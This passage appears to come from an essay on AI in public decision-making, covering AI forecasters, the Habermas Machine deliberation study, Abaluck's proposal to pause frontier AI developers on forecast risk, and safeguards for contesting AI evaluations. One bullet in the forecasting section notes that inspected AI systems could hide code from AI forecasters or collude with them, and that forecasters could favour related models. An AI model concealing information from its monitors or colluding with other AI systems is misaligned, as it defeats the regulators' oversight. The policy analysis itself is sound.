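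People who are generally enthusiastic about AI forecasts may still reject unwelcome ones. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, a cause the writer's movement had put money and effort into. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. The writer decided that this was probably not the kind of question they were good at, but admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they seriously challenged his views.

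The best-known experiment on AI in democratic debate gave the AI a smaller role. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked as follows:

1. Members of a small group wrote down their opinions on a political or social issue.
2. The AI drafted a statement meant to express what they had in common.
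3. The members criticized the draft.
4. The AI revised it in light of their criticisms.

*Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes a study of 5,734 people in Britain, who preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. Groups were less divided after using the AI, but not after only sharing opinions. The results were similar in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's demographics.

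People preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, which is a modest lead. The AI's statements presented the majority's position better than the human ones did, but they were not significantly different in how well they included the minority's. Tessler and colleagues designed the system to maximize the group's approval. As with AI-written Community Notes, approval doesn't show that a statement is true or that the policy it supports would work.

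The experiment's results are encouraging for using AI to draft text that people can criticize and reject. The experiment didn't test whether people would let an AI decide. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate, not replace them.

### Letting forecasts regulate AI developers

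One recent proposal would give AI evaluators much more power. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, argues that regulators can't wait until an AI system has shown a dangerous ability, because by then it may be too late. Forecasts would trigger the regulation instead:

1. A government agency, or an outside body under contract to it, builds several AI forecasters.
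2. The forecasters can read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI developer.
3. Each forecaster estimates the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer's work goes ahead.
4. If the risk passes a threshold, the developer has to pause.
5. Work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed low for a fixed period.

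The questions would be as exact as those on betting sites. One example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. For the incident to count, access to GPT-7 would have to be a substantial cause.

Such disasters are too rare to provide a track record, so Abaluck would first test the forecasters on more common events, such as the release dates of new models and their scores on future benchmarks. In June 2026 the proposal rated the best models about equal to the public's median forecast and below superforecasters. A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that models roughly matched superforecasters, but on ordinary questions. A forecaster who predicts release dates well may still be bad at estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

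The trigger would also make its own accuracy harder to check. If a forecast of disaster leads to a pause, nobody will find out whether the disaster would have happened. Lazar describes the same problem with algorithms that predict reoffending. A defendant whom the judge keeps in jail never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong.

Abaluck leaves the threshold open, suggesting only that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly be too high. How to combine several risks is also undecided, though one suggestion is to use the highest. That makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the agency tracks four risks each month, and each forecast has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

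1 − 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 91%

In practice, mistakes would tend to persist from month to month, so false alarms would be less frequent but last longer. A higher threshold would lead to fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. How to balance these errors is a political decision about how much progress to give up for safety.

The rule for ending a pause has a subtler flaw because it relies on conditional forecasts. These could make resuming look safe simply because regulators would allow it only when it was safe. Abaluck accepts that causal forecasts are more relevant in principle but thinks they would depend heavily on the details of the regulation. The agency could at least ask what would happen if it ended the pause today for reasons unrelated to safety.

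Control over the forecasters would be valuable, and several groups could try to abuse it:

- **Developers** could hide research. Abaluck proposes audits, large fines and criminal penalties for deliberate concealment.
- **AI systems under inspection** could hide code from the forecasters or collude with them. Abaluck would use forecasters of different origins and keep developers from knowing which ones, but doesn't expect to prevent all evasion.
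- **Companies that supply the forecasters** would be judging rivals, because the forecasters would run on leading commercial models. Abaluck would keep them in secure environments so that no code could leak, but this doesn't stop a forecaster from favoring models related to itself.
- **The government** could pick forecasters or thresholds to suit its friends. The proposal has much less to offer against this.

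The forecasters would release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. This secrecy is reasonable because the explanations could contain trade secrets or help someone evade the system, but the Dutch government also had a reason for keeping SyRI secret. A developer facing a pause would have to contest a probability without seeing what produced it, and the public would have to trust both sides.

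### Safeguards and what they cost

A government that wants to use AI evaluations can make them easier to contest, but every way of doing so has a price.

| Safeguard | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Publish the outcomes, weights and evidence | People can aim at the score, as Campbell's law predicts |
| Let independent inspectors see whatever has to stay secret | The public has to trust the inspectors |
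| Invite outside experts and affected groups to test the evaluator before anyone uses it | Delay, which can be hard to afford in an emergency |
| Allow appeals before a decision takes effect | Slower decisions, and staff able to investigate objections |
| Make a named official responsible for each decision | The official may approve whatever the AI recommends, to be safe |
| Run randomized trials of some programs that the evaluator rejects | Money for programs that will often fail |
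| End the evaluator's role after a few years unless the legislature renews it | Less certainty for the people running programs |

The trials are worth more than they might seem, because without them nobody finds out when the evaluator wrongly rejects a program.

Letting officials overrule the evaluator can also make decisions worse. Suppose the evaluator gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right 80% of the time. If officials overturn a fifth of its verdicts and are no better than chance at spotting its mistakes, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Overruling helps only if more than half of the overturned verdicts were wrong. A ministry should therefore record every override and later check which side was right.

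That record may show that officials should overrule the evaluator less often. It can't show whether the evaluator was pursuing the right outcomes, so the power to change those outcomes has to stay with people voters can remove. To use that power, a government needs enough analysts of its own to govern without the evaluator, and it must keep paying them even in years when the evaluator outperforms them.
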